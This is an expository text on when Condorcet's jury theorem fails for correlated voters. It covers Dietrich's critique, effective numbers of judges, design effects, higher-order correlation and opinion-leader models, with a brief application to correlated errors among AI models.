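*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) explains why the theorem does not apply just because votes are independent once we fix the problem. The argument for applying it combines competence over all cases with independence within a single case. Consider a panel of judges in a criminal court. Misleading evidence is rare, so each judge is right more often than wrong over all the panel's cases. Shared evidence can make the judges' votes correlated across cases, but the votes are independent within one case with its particular evidence. Combining these two facts leads to the wrong conclusion that a large panel would be almost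 infallible.

It is a mistake to combine a claim about competence that averages over many cases with a claim about independence that holds one case fixed. Dietrich argues that the two claims are hardly ever both justified for the same probabilities.

If we fix the case, the judges' votes are plausibly independent, because only private causes, such as whether a judge slept well or missed a remark, can still vary. But we can no longer assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's footage. A judge will rarely get that case right, except by not paying attention. An outsider can't easily check whether a case is misleading in this way. If almost every judge would vote to convict, the probability that a judge gets the case right is close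 to 1 or close to 0, but the outsider can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

Fixing the evidence that voters share can also remove the variation that makes a large group useful. Dietrich considers perfectly rational voters whose evidence is all public. Hunger and tiredness don't affect their beliefs, so once we fix the evidence, their votes are no longer random, and each voter is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

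If we let the case vary instead, competence is a reasonable assumption, but independence fails. Suppose we learn that the correct answer is yes and that 99 of the first 100 voters said no. They probably faced misleading circumstances, so the next voter probably said no too. The more facts we fix, the more plausible independence becomes, but the more likely it is that some combination of those facts would mislead most judges.

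Dietrich thinks this explains why scholars disagree about whether discussion before a vote undermines independence. Those who say it does usually have a varying case in mind, while those who deny it hold the case fixed.

Voters can plausibly be independent on each problem and competent on average, but these two conditions together do not make large groups reliable. In an example by Dietrich and Spiekermann, each voter has a 0.99 probability of being right on the easy half of problems and a 0.49 probability on the hard half. Each voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a majority of 1,001 voters is right only about 63% of the time, and this falls toward 50% as the group grows. On hard problems, the voters' slight disadvantage hardly matters in a small group, but it makes the majority of a very large group almost certain to be wrong.

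### When voters are more often competent than not

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one, *tendency to competence*. It applies the condition on success rates described earlier for interchangeable judges to the problems a group may face. For example, the group must be at least as likely to face a problem on which its judges have a success rate of 0.7 as one on which they have a rate of 0.3, and the same holds for 0.51 and 0.49. All judges must also have the same success rate on any given problem.

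Under this premise, and if votes are independent on each problem, majority accuracy again never falls as the group grows. It approaches the probability that the facts are truth-conducive (the success rate is above one half) plus half the probability that they are neutral (the rate is exactly one half), the same form of limit as for interchangeable judges. The error rate therefore doesn't approach zero unless the facts are always truth-conducive. *Odds Law* (2026) calls the remaining error rate a "shared-cause voting floor".

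To see why the premise works, return to the gain from adding two judges. In the formula given earlier, it is proportional to

$$p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

Replacing p = 0.7 with p = 0.3 doesn't change the product of the first two factors, but it reverses the sign of the last. Adding two judges therefore raises the majority's accuracy on a problem with a success rate of 0.7 by exactly as much as it lowers it on a problem with a rate of 0.3. If the easier problem is at least as common, the total gain is at least as large as the total loss. The same holds for every other pair of rates that add up to 1.

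One of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations has the following success rates.

| Success rate on the problem | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Problems differ in the rate at which judges get them right, and every rate above one half is more common than the rate equally far below it. A single judge is right 57% of the time, and the majority of a panel of nine is right 61% of the time. The majority of a very large panel is right 65% of the time, which is the share of problems with a rate above one half.

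Condorcet's theorem gives little reason to educate voters, since it implies that a large electorate of barely competent voters is already almost always right. Under the new theorem, education can make a large electorate more accurate by raising voters' success rate on some problems from below one half to above it. If the rate rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on one problem in ten, the majority vote of a very large electorate becomes ten percentage points more accurate. Raising the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 on those problems would not change the majority's accuracy.

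The townspeople who followed the radio forecast showed that a larger group can do worse than a smaller one when the tendency to competence fails. This can also happen when misleading problems are much rarer. Suppose judges have a success rate of 0.8 on 80% of problems and 0.3 on the other 20%. Their majority is more accurate at every finite size than that of the 80/20 judges, whose success rate on misleading problems is 0.2. But they violate the tendency to competence, because a rate of 0.3 occurs on a fifth of problems and a rate of 0.7 never occurs.

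| Majority accuracy | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | 15 judges | 31 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems (rate 0.8) | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Misleading problems (rate 0.3) | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| All problems | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.800 |

Accuracy peaks at just under 0.807 with 13 judges, then declines toward 0.80 as more are added. Going from one judge to three adds 7.7 percentage points to overall accuracy through ordinary problems and subtracts 1.7 through misleading ones. With 13 judges, the majority already solves 99.3% of ordinary problems, so more judges can improve that figure very little. The majority still solves about 6% of misleading problems by luck, and that share shrinks as judges are added.

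The decline in this example is too small to matter much, and a panel of 101 is still far better than a single judge. But with rates of 0.99 and 0.49, a very large group is much worse than one judge. Enlarging a group reduces accuracy the most when the success rate on hard problems is just below one half, because a small group still gets almost half of those problems right and a very large group gets almost all of them wrong.

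Dietrich and Spiekermann regard distributions with only two success rates as artificial, and expect the premise to hold for more realistic ones. That is plausible if rates vary widely around 0.8 on ordinary problems, so that rates near 0.7 are common. It is less plausible if a recurring common cause, such as a defect in a widely used data set, gives many problems a similar rate just below one half. Both patterns can have the same average success rate, so observers would need to know the rates on individual problems to tell them apart.

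### Can fresh evidence restore the classical limit?

Judges need not share their evidence. If each new judge brings a new observation, and the observations are independent given the state and more likely right than wrong, then adding judges adds information. Dietrich and List accept that the majority's probability of being right would then approach one. But this requires an unlimited supply of separate clues, with nothing between the state and the votes that affects more than one vote.

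Hong and Page distinguish generated signals, which the state produces, from interpreted signals, which are judges' readings of available information. They think independence given the state is a reasonable starting assumption for generated signals but an unlikely one for interpreted signals. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) represents the two kinds of signal with different causal diagrams, much as Dietrich and List do for juries.

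The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates generated evidence with doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient, and chemists who each run their own experiment to see whether a liquid contains a certain molecule. A second test adds information, whereas a second doctor reading the first test's result would add an interpretation. In principle, the doctors could keep testing until they were almost certain.

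Even in these examples, the tests may share a hidden cause of error. The patient's physiology or the liquid's acidity could make every test unreliable. Suppose each test is right 80% of the time in most patients, but 5% of patients have a condition that makes each test wrong 80% of the time. One test is then right 77% of the time, and the majority of nine tests is right 93% of the time. Adding more tests of this kind can't raise the majority's accuracy above 95%, but a different kind of test, which the condition doesn't affect, could exceed that limit.

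The reply is therefore most realistic where people can produce new evidence and vary their methods enough to avoid a common fault, and much less realistic where they can only interpret existing evidence. In late 2007, economic advisers had only one US economy to observe, and adding a hundredth adviser could not create another. Courts usually must judge a past event that left a limited number of traces. Votes on a mathematical conjecture are different, because logic alone determines the answer and no evidence is missing in principle. But mathematicians can still share a misleading intuition, so a large majority of them can be wrong too.

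Many groups fall between these extremes, with members who share some sources but not others. Dietrich and Spiekermann model such a group in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024). Each source gives evidence of a certain strength for one of two options, and each judge adds up the evidence from her sources and votes for the option it favours. Evidence that many judges hold then counts too much in the vote.

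For example, suppose the first source favours yes with a strength of 1, the second favours no with a strength of 0.5, and the third favours no with a strength of 2. If Anna has only the first source, Ben has the first and second, and Carl has only the third, Anna and Ben vote yes and outvote Carl, although the combined evidence favours no by 1.5. This happens because Anna and Ben both rely on the first source, while only Carl has the third, which is the strongest.

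New judges can make a group more accurate if they bring sources that nobody else had, but the total evidence in the group's sources limits its accuracy. Suppose there are nine independent sources, each of which points to the correct option 69% of the time. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, one judge who added up the evidence from all nine would be right about 93% of the time, and no group could do better, however large. If each judge consults just one source at random, the majority of a very large group is right only about 89% of the time, because the vote reflects how many sources favour each option but not how strongly.

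## How many independent judges is a correlated group worth?

One way to value a group of correlated judges is to ask how many independent judges would do equally well. The usual answer is the *effective number of judges*, which is the number of independent judges whose average judgment would vary as much as the group's. By this measure, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent judges, and no number of such judges is worth more than 2.

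### The effective number and its ceiling

Suppose n judges each estimate the cost of a bridge. Each estimate has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum consists of n variances of σ² and, because each judge can be paired with n − 1 others, n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

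$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the number of correct votes, as shown earlier. The formula therefore works for verdicts as well as estimates if we score a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average is the share of judges who are right.

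The variance of the average also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. It is as if each judge's error had a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance never falls below ρσ², which is the variance of the average of 1/ρ independent judges.

| Correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
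| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.65 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.3 are worth fewer than four independent ones. Negative correlation makes n_eff larger than n. The five judges who emptied the urn have an infinite n_eff. Each time, exactly three of them are right, so the group's average never varies.

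Correlation limits how much a group can gain from averaging, but it does not change how quickly the gains run out. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, work this out for averages of economic forecasts. Adding one forecaster to a group of k lowers the variance by

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{k(k+1)}$$

Going from ten forecasters to eleven therefore reduces the variance only 1.8% as much as going from one to two, whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.8. Five forecasters always achieve 80% of the reduction that an unlimited number would. That maximum reduction is all of the variance if the forecasters are independent, but only a fifth of it if their correlation is 0.8.

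Diebold and colleagues also show that no weighted average does better than the simple one if all the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. Real judges seldom are, but if we draw panels of a given size at random from a pool, the same formula gives the expected variance of a panel's average, with ρ replaced by the average covariance divided by the average variance.

### From village surveys to expert advice

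The formula first became standard in survey research. Interviewing many people in the same village saves travel time, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview there adds less information than one elsewhere. In his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, the statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with the *design effect*, which is the variance of an estimate from the actual sample divided by its variance if the same number of people had been picked entirely at random. For clusters of b people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. n_eff is the effective sample size of a single cluster of n judges.

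Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, give an example with clusters of 50 people and a correlation of 0.10. The design effect is 5.9, so the 50 people provide as much information as about eight people chosen at random. The same correlation would have a negligible effect in a cluster of two, but here each person is paired with 49 others.

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied the same idea to expert advice twenty years after Kish's book. They calculated how uncertain a decision maker remains after hearing several equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty (described in Broomell and Budescu, *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, 2009). The result was Kish's formula. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), they called the resulting ceilings "remarkably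 low".

Suppose one expert's estimate of the bridge's cost has a standard error of $10 million. Four independent experts would cut this to $5 million. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts can bring it below about $7.1 million. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of another expert can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited supply of experts can be worth considerably less than perfect information. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually adds.

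Robin Hogarth had reached a similar formula in 1978 from the correlation between experts' opinions and the truth. He concluded that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is worth more than adding the most accurate individuals. Broomell and Budescu regard his formula and Clemen and Winkler's as essentially equivalent. The algebra is the same, but Hogarth's ρ is the correlation between the experts' opinions, while Clemen and Winkler's is the correlation between their errors, and the two can be very different.

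Suppose each expert's opinions have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, and the experts' errors are independent. Their opinions still have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, because they all partly track the truth. Putting 0.36 into the formula gives a ceiling of 2.8 independent experts, although the average of enough such experts would match the truth almost exactly. To find how many independent judges a group is worth, we therefore need the correlation between their errors.

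### Families of judges

Judges often come in families, such as economists trained at the same university or AI models from the same developer. Suppose that each family has m members, that errors have a correlation of ρ_w within a family and a lower correlation of ρ_b between families, and that there are n judges in all. Each judge then has m − 1 relatives and n − m non-relatives, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_w+(n-m)\rho_b}$$

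If there is no correlation between families, this is the effective size of one of Kish's village samples. As the families grow while their number F stays fixed, n_eff approaches F / (ρ_w + (F − 1)ρ_b). If the number of families grows instead, n_eff approaches 1/ρ_b, however strong the correlation within each family.

The table shows some panels with a correlation of 0.6 within families and 0.2 between them.

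| Panel | Number of judges | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| Three families of three | 9 | 2.65 |
| The same, plus a fourth member for one family | 10 | 2.66 |
| The same nine, plus one judge from a new family | 10 | 2.84 |
| Three families of four | 12 | 2.73 |
| Four families of three | 12 | 3.00 |
| Three families with unlimited members | unlimited | 3.00 |
| Unlimited families of three | unlimited | 5.00 |

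With three families of three judges, adding a tenth judge from a new family raises n_eff about fifteen times as much as adding one from an existing family. Adding a fourth family of three raises n_eff as much as adding unlimited members to the three existing families.

A new member can make the average worse. Two independent judges are worth 2, but if an exact copy of one of them joins, the group is worth only 1.8, because the copied judge now has two-thirds of the weight. Families of uneven size cause the same problem on a larger scale. An article in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005) reports that the Norwegian sample in the first European Social Survey had about 19 people per cluster, but the clusters were so uneven that the sample had the variance expected from equal clusters of about 44. Applying the formula to the average cluster size would have greatly overestimated how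 much the sample was worth.

### Counting with eigenvalues

If judges don't fall into neat families, each pair may have a different correlation. A *correlation matrix* is a table of these correlations, with 1s on the diagonal. Its *eigenvalues* are n numbers that add up to n and describe how the judges' variation is divided among n separate patterns. If the judges are independent, every eigenvalue is 1. If the judges are always right or wrong together, there is only one pattern, so one eigenvalue is n and the rest are 0.

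*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) defines a second effective number, n divided by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The idea comes from climate science, where *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999) examines ways to estimate how many independently varying patterns a set of measurements contains. If all correlations equal ρ, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the two effective numbers are identical.

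If the correlations differ, the eigenvalue version can't be higher than n_eff and is usually lower. The largest eigenvalue is the highest variance that any set of weights whose squares add up to 1 can produce, so it is at least as high as the variance from equal weights. For the nine AI models that Kohli tested, the two versions gave 2.16 and 2.18, so the unequal correlations made little difference.

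The two versions can be further apart when some judges are near-duplicates. Suppose four judges are exact copies of each other and a fifth is independent. The simple average of all five has an n_eff of 25/17, or about 1.5. The largest eigenvalue is 4, because the four copies vary together, so the eigenvalue version gives 5/4. But a decision maker who knows about the copying can count the four copies as one judge, and the panel is then worth 2. The number of independent judges a group is worth therefore also depends on the method of combining their judgments.

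Another eigenvalue formula, from *Estimates of Spatial Degrees of Freedom* (Fraedrich and colleagues, 1995), divides n² by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With equal correlations ρ, this equals n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.3 count as 5.2 instead of 2.6. The formula is useful for estimating how many distinct patterns weather data contain, but it overstates how much a group of judges gains from averaging.

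### The accuracy-equivalent number

Someone who relies on a majority vote wants to know how often the majority is right, and the variance of the average doesn't fully determine that. The *accuracy-equivalent number* is the number of independent judges of the same competence whose majority would be right as often as the correlated group's. To find it, we calculate the correlated group's majority accuracy, then use the binomial formula to find how many independent judges would match it. An even-sized group that breaks ties by tossing a coin is exactly as accurate as a group with one judge fewer, so accuracy rises only at odd sizes and the answer is usually a range.

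The 80/20 judges, whose success rate is 0.8 on ordinary questions and 0.2 on misleading ones, have a competence of 0.68 and a correlation of about 0.26. A majority of three independent judges with this competence is right with probability 0.758, and a majority of five with probability 0.809.

| Number of 80/20 judges | n_eff | Majority accuracy | Accuracy-equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.738 | between 1 and 3 |
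| 9 | 2.89 | 0.788 | between 3 and 5 |
| Unlimited | 3.78 | 0.800 | between 3 and 5 |

Here, by either measure, even an unlimited number of 80/20 judges is worth only about four independent ones, although the group's accuracy is closer to that of five independent judges than to that of three.

The measures give different values for the town that follows the radio forecast. Its residents' votes have a correlation of 0.25, so n_eff approaches 4 as the town grows. But the majority's accuracy approaches that of a single resident, so the accuracy-equivalent number approaches 1. The n_eff formula uses only the variance of the share of residents who are right, while the majority's accuracy depends on how often that share falls below one half, which happens whenever the forecast is wrong.

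### Different questions, difficulty and shared bias

A group's effective number depends on the question. The statistician Maurice Kendall points out in his foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* that a survey has a separate design effect for each variable it measures. Kish and colleagues found that the correlations for different variables in the same survey could differ by a factor of 100. With a correlation of 0.01 instead of 0.10, their cluster of 50 people would be worth about 34 people chosen at random, not eight. Similarly, a panel of economists may be worth many independent judges on the price of wheat and very few on the risk of a banking crisis, if they share a theory of banking but not of farming.

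Differences in question difficulty create correlation even if the judges have nothing misleading in common. In the earlier example, each judge has a success rate of 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.6 on the other half, and the judges vote independently on every question. A panel of 101 is worth 101 independent judges on the easy questions alone or the hard questions alone. Over both kinds together, the correlation is 0.12 and the panel is worth only 7.8, because each judge's result is a clue to whether the question was easy, and so to how likely the other judges are to be right.

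Kohli tried to measure how much of the correlation between AI models' mistakes comes from some questions being harder than others. He sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about the answer. Within each level, he randomly shuffled each model's mistakes among the questions. This preserves each model's error rate at each level but breaks any other link between the models' mistakes. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation. But the test measures difficulty for humans, and a question that the annotators agree on may still be hard for every AI model. Shuffling also removes correlation caused by that difficulty, so the test probably understates the role of difficulty.

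A bias that affects every question equally doesn't have to show up in the correlation. Suppose surveyors measure many fields with tapes from the same faulty batch, which add 3 centimetres to every measurement. Each surveyor also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their averages, and these don't, so ρ is 0 and n_eff equals the number of surveyors. But the average of a thousand surveyors' measurements is still about 3 centimetres too long.

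Diebold and colleagues would detect this bias when estimating ρ, because they multiply the forecasters' raw errors together without first subtracting the average error. For the surveyors, their method gives a ρ of 0.5 and a ceiling of 2. That ceiling is right for the mean squared error, which falls from 18 with one surveyor toward 9 as more are added.

A competence below one half on every question is the yes-or-no equivalent of the faulty tapes. If 101 independent judges each have a competence of 0.4, their n_eff is 101, but their majority is almost always wrong.

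## Can two groups with the same correlation differ in accuracy?

Two groups with the same correlation can differ in accuracy, sometimes widely, because correlation is measured between pairs of judges, while a majority's accuracy depends on how many judges are right at once. For example, two groups of three can have the same competence and the same correlation between every pair, and therefore the same n_eff, yet one majority can be right 60% of the time and the other 87%.

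### Three judges

Take three interchangeable judges of competence p. Let s be the probability that a given pair are both right, and t the probability that all three are. A given pair is right while the third judge is wrong with probability s − t, and there are three pairs, so majority accuracy is

$$3(s-t)+t = 3s-2t$$

For three judges, competence p and correlation ρ determine the probability that two given judges are both right, s = p² + ρp(1 − p), but only limit the probability that all three are right, t. If p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, then s = 0.532. The probability that nobody is right, 1 − 3p + 3s − t, would be negative if t exceeded 0.496. The probability that only one particular judge is right, p − 2s + t, would be negative if t were below 0.364. Majority accuracy, 3s − 2t, therefore lies between 0.604 and 0.868.

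| | All three right | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0.343 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.027 | 0.784 |
| Least accurate group with ρ = 0.2 | 0.496 | 0.108 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.604 |
| Most accurate group with ρ = 0.2 | 0.364 | 0.504 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.868 |

All three groups cast an average of 2.1 correct votes per question, but the votes are distributed differently. The least accurate group wastes many of its correct votes. On half of all questions, all three judges are correct when two would be enough, and on another 40%, a single correct judge is outvoted. In the most accurate group, no correct judge is ever outvoted, because whenever the majority is wrong, all three judges are wrong. This might happen if some questions are impossible for everyone and the judges' weaknesses are otherwise so different that no two make a mistake on the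 same question. The group's majority is more accurate than that of independent judges, even though every pair of its judges is positively correlated.

Even groups with zero correlation can differ in accuracy. Three judges of competence 0.7 can be independent in every pair and still have a majority accuracy anywhere from 0.73 to 0.91, because two judges' results together may help predict the third's. Condorcet's theorem requires the whole group to be jointly independent, which checking every pair can't establish.

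### Separating pairs from larger sets

In 1961 the statistician R. R. Bahadur published a formula that splits the dependence among yes-or-no variables into a part for pairs, a part for triples and so on. Serguei Kaniovski, an economist, applied it to juries. The formula gives each vote a score of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) if it is right and −p/√(p(1 − p)) if it is wrong, so that scores average zero and have a variance of 1. The correlation ρ is the average product of two judges' scores, and the *third-order correlation* ρ₃ is the average product of three judges' scores. The probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes is then

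$$\Pr(\text{pattern}) = \Pr(\text{pattern if independent}) \times \Big(1+\rho\sum_{i<j} z_iz_j+\rho_3\sum_{i<j<k} z_iz_jz_k+\dots\Big)$$

where zᵢ is judge i's score in that pattern.

Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, works through three judges with a competence of 0.75, a correlation of 0.2 and a third-order correlation of zero. A right vote scores 0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If all three are right, the product for each pair is 1/3, the products add up to 1, and the bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, so the probability of that pattern rises from 0.422 under independence to 0.506. If two particular judges are right and the third is wrong, the products are 1/3, −1 and −1, the bracket is 2/3, and the probability falls from 0.141 to 0.094. The majority is right with probability 0.506 + 3 × 0.094, or about 0.788, compared with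 0.844 for independent judges.

Setting all the higher-order terms to zero gives a compact formula for a group of any size. Let Bₖ(p) be the probability that at least k of n independent judges are right, and Bₖ′(p) its rate of change as p increases. The probability that at least k of the correlated judges are right is

$$B_k(p)+\frac{(n-1)\rho}{2}\left(\frac{k-1}{n-1}-p\right)B_k'(p)$$

For a simple majority, (k − 1)/(n − 1) is one half, so positive correlation always lowers the accuracy of competent judges. For three judges the formula reduces to

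$$p+p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3\rho)$$

In this model, three judges beat one only if their correlation is below 1/3, whatever their competence. With p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.4, their majority is right with probability 0.545, slightly below a single judge's 0.55. Adding two more judges with the same correlation lowers it to 0.520. Kaniovski concludes that it may be better to hire one expert than several if competence is low, and that a jury may need to grow substantially before the added members improve its accuracy.

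That conclusion depends heavily on the third-order correlation being zero. Three judges with p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.4 can have a majority accuracy as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.70, depending on t. Knowing that the correlation is 0.4 is therefore not enough to tell whether the panel is less accurate than one of its members.

The model also restricts how correlated a group can be. If ρ is too high, the formula gives some patterns a negative probability. Kaniovski and Zaigraev show that the largest possible ρ lies between 1/(n − 1) and 2/(n − 1), depending on competence, so it is at most 0.25 for nine judges and 0.02 for 101. They recommend the model for committees rather than electorates. The limit is this low because the model sets the higher-order terms to zero. They attribute it to the assumption that judges are interchangeable, but the 80/20 judges described earlier are interchangeable and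 have a correlation of 0.26 however many of them there are.

Restoring the third-order term can raise or lower the majority's calculated accuracy. Kaniovski and Zaigraev calculate that a positive third-order correlation always lowers the accuracy of a three-judge majority. With nine judges, it lowers accuracy if competence is below about 0.69 and raises it above that.

Higher-order terms can cancel the effect of pairwise correlation entirely. For three judges, this happens when the increase over independence in t, the probability that all three are right, is 1.5 times the increase in s, the probability that a given pair is right. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, s is 0.042 higher than under independence, so t must be 0.063 higher, or 0.406. The majority is then right with probability 3 × 0.532 − 2 × 0.406 = 0.784, the same as for independent judges. At this competence, t can satisfy the rule for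 any correlation from 0 to 0.6, which keeps the majority's accuracy at 0.784. Kaniovski (2009) proves in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* that such distributions exist for juries of every size. According to Karge, Kaniovski went on in 2010 to characterise the distributions under which dependence makes a jury better or worse.

### A quota that correlation does not affect

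Some groups act on an answer only if more than a bare majority supports it. The formula above shows that as the required number of votes k rises, pairwise correlation matters less and then starts to help. It has no effect when (k − 1)/(n − 1) equals p, so the *correlation-robust quota* is k = 1 + (n − 1)p votes. Pivato credits this result to Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011).

The robust quota for nine judges of competence 0.75 is seven. The table gives the probability that the right answer gets the required number of votes when all higher-order terms are zero.

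| Votes required | Independent judges | Judges with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 0.951 | 0.873 |
| 7 (robust quota) | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 0.075 | 0.165 |

Correlation spreads the number of correct votes more widely around its average, which is 6.75 here. More questions end with four correct votes or fewer, which makes a simple majority less accurate, but more also end with all nine correct, which makes a unanimity rule more accurate. Correlation has little net effect on accuracy when the quota is close to the average.

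The robust quota is a poor choice when accuracy is the main goal, since a simple majority of the correlated judges is still far more accurate. Kaniovski recommends it only where limiting the effect of correlation matters more than accuracy. It may suit an organisation that has to predict how often a panel will approve a correct proposal without knowing how correlated its members are. Even then, the prediction depends on the higher-order terms being zero.

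An observer who knows nothing about the correlations can still put limits on accuracy. Kaniovski gives the bounds for a group that needs k correct votes:

$$\max\left\{\frac{np-k+1}{n-k+1},\,0\right\}\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\min\left\{\frac{np}{k},\,1\right\}$$

The upper bound holds because a group's average number of correct votes limits how often it can reach a correct majority. Three judges of competence 0.6 cast 1.8 correct votes per question on average and need two, so their majority is right at most 90% of the time. A group reaches the lower bound when its judges are all correct whenever the majority is right, and one correct vote short of a majority whenever it is wrong. With p = 0.7 the lower bound is 0.55 for three judges, 0.46 for nine and 0.41 for 101, so it falls as the group grows. *Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury* (2012) treats the lower bound as the downside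 risk of entrusting a decision to a jury, and finds that it may fall below one half in large juries that are not too competent.

### Judges who copy a leader

The most studied example of a group whose pairwise correlation looks harmless is one with an opinion leader, a model Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced in 1989. It has the same structure as the example of the neighbours and their radio forecast, with a leader in place of the forecast. Everyone has competence p, each judge copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes on a private opinion, and any two judges have a correlation of π².

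If the leader is wrong, a judge is right only by not copying and by having a correct private opinion, which has probability (1 − π)p. A very large group overrules a wrong leader if this exceeds one half, which means that

$$\pi < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

Above that threshold the majority of a very large group always sides with the leader and is exactly as accurate as the leader.

For judges of competence 0.7, the threshold copying rate is 0.286. If they copy the leader 30% of the time, their correlation is only 0.09, and the usual formula gives an unlimited number of them an n_eff of 11. Eleven independent judges of this competence would have a majority accuracy of 0.92. But the copying judges are right 79% of the time when the leader is right and 49% of the time when the leader is wrong, so their majority accuracy tends to 0.70 as the group grows.

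A second group can have the same competence and correlation without any such limit. Suppose its members have a success rate of 0.8375 on half of the questions and 0.5625 on the other half, which are merely harder.

| Majority accuracy | 3 judges | 9 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who copy a leader (ρ = 0.09) | 0.766 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.70 |
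| Judges facing easy and hard questions (ρ = 0.09) | 0.761 | 0.821 | 0.949 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| Independent judges | 0.784 | 0.901 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 1 |

The two correlated groups have the same n_eff at every size. With nine judges they are about equally accurate, and an observer would need a long record of their verdicts to tell them apart. With 1,001 judges, one group is almost always right and the other is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

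As with the radio forecast, small groups often overrule a wrong leader by luck, so a wrong leader does noticeable harm only in large groups. Accuracy peaks at about 0.838 with 21 judges and falls to 0.71 only with about 10,000. In panels the size of most committees and courts, the effect is much the same as that of any other correlation of 0.09.

The leader's group has close to the lowest accuracy possible for its competence and correlation. By Ladha's inequality, a very large group with the same values has an accuracy of at least 0.68.

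When judges are only slightly better than chance, a little copying is enough to hold a large group to the accuracy of one judge. At a competence of 0.55, the threshold is a copying probability of 1/11, which gives a correlation of 1/121, or about 0.008. At that correlation n_eff is at most 121, and 121 independent judges would have a majority accuracy of about 0.87. But if the judges copy the leader slightly more often than one time in eleven, the majority's accuracy approaches 0.55 as the group grows.

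Karge also considers a leader whose competence, q, differs from the judges'. The covariance between two judges' votes is π²q(1 − q), whatever the judges' own competence, so it is highest when the leader is right half the time and zero when the leader is always right or always wrong. For example, if judges with a private competence of 0.7 copy an always-wrong leader 30% of the time, their votes are independent and have zero correlation, but each judge is right only 49% of the time. The majority of a very large group of such judges is almost always wrong.

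Karge restates the threshold as a limit on ρ so that results can pass between models that describe dependence through leaders and models that use correlation. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is (1 − 1/(2p))², or 0.082 for judges of competence 0.7. Below it, if the leader is as competent as the other judges, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. The limit works for groups whose dependence comes from a leader, but it doesn't carry over to other groups with the same correlation. For example, judges who are right with probability 0.78 on 72.4% of questions and 0.49 on the rest also have an overall competence of 0.7. Their correlation is 0.08, which is under the limit, but their majority's accuracy approaches only 0.72.

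### When dependence helps

Negative correlation is the simplest way for dependence to improve accuracy, and Ladha's opposed schools of thought relied on it. If three judges of competence 0.7 have a correlation of −0.2, their majority is right between 86% and 95% of the time, depending on the pattern of votes. Even the least favourable pattern makes the majority more accurate than that of three independent judges of the same competence.

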